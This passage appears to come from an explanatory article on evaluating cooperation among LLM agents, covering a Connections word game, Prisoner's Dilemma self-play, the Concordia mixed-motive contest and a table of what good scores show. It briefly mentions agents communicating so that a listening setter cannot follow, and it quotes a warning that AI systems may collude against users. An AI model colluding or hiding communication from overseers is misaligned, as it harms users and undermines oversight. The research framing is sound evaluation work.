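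Similarity may lead copies of one model to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Connections it also helps the setter. A model that would readily cooperate with its copies could therefore score low in self-play, and one that would defect could score high against a different setter. For example, RLGaming's agent had the highest Codenames rating of the five small agents, but the team reported that its trained agents ended up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the highest total won the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, so it rewarded finishing ahead of the others.

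*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a broader contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents faced unfamiliar social situations in which they had to haggle over prices, choose a pub with friends who preferred different ones, or decide whether to join a strike. Sometimes most of the players were copies of the same agent, and sometimes the agent was a newcomer among players with a different strategy.

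The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, which is far behind current models, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. But several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which is a good reason not to generalise from one familiar game.

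### Which claims a good result would support

A Connections score measures how well agents communicate in front of a listener who is not meant to understand, not how well they cooperate in general. Kundu and colleagues warn that cooperation between AI systems is not always desirable, because the systems may collude against users or other people.

The table covers cases in which different models play the three roles, the clue-giver still favours its partner after the partner and setter swap places, and researchers have controlled for vocabulary, spelling and rule-following.

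| Claim | Would the result support it? | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| The guessers can beat this setter with words like these | Yes | New words and more games, to make the estimate more precise |
| The clue-giver adapts its clues to its listeners | Yes | The first few clues after a swap, to distinguish knowledge of the listeners from trial and error |
| The clue-giver represents what the other players know | Partly | Planted facts, and forecasts that researchers alter to see whether the clue changes |
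| The agents would coordinate with unfamiliar partners | Only with partners like those tested | Matches with new models and with people |
| The agents would work well in a software team | No | The same coding tasks alone and in pairs |
| The agents would keep their promises | No | Tasks in which partners rely on commitments that researchers can check |
| The agents would help when they gain nothing by it | No | Tasks with free sharing, in which software automates one side of the exchange |
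| The agents would cooperate when their interests conflict | No | Mixed-motive games with varied payoffs and partners |
| Agents with low scores cannot work together | No | The same game without a setter, and joint tasks with open discussion |
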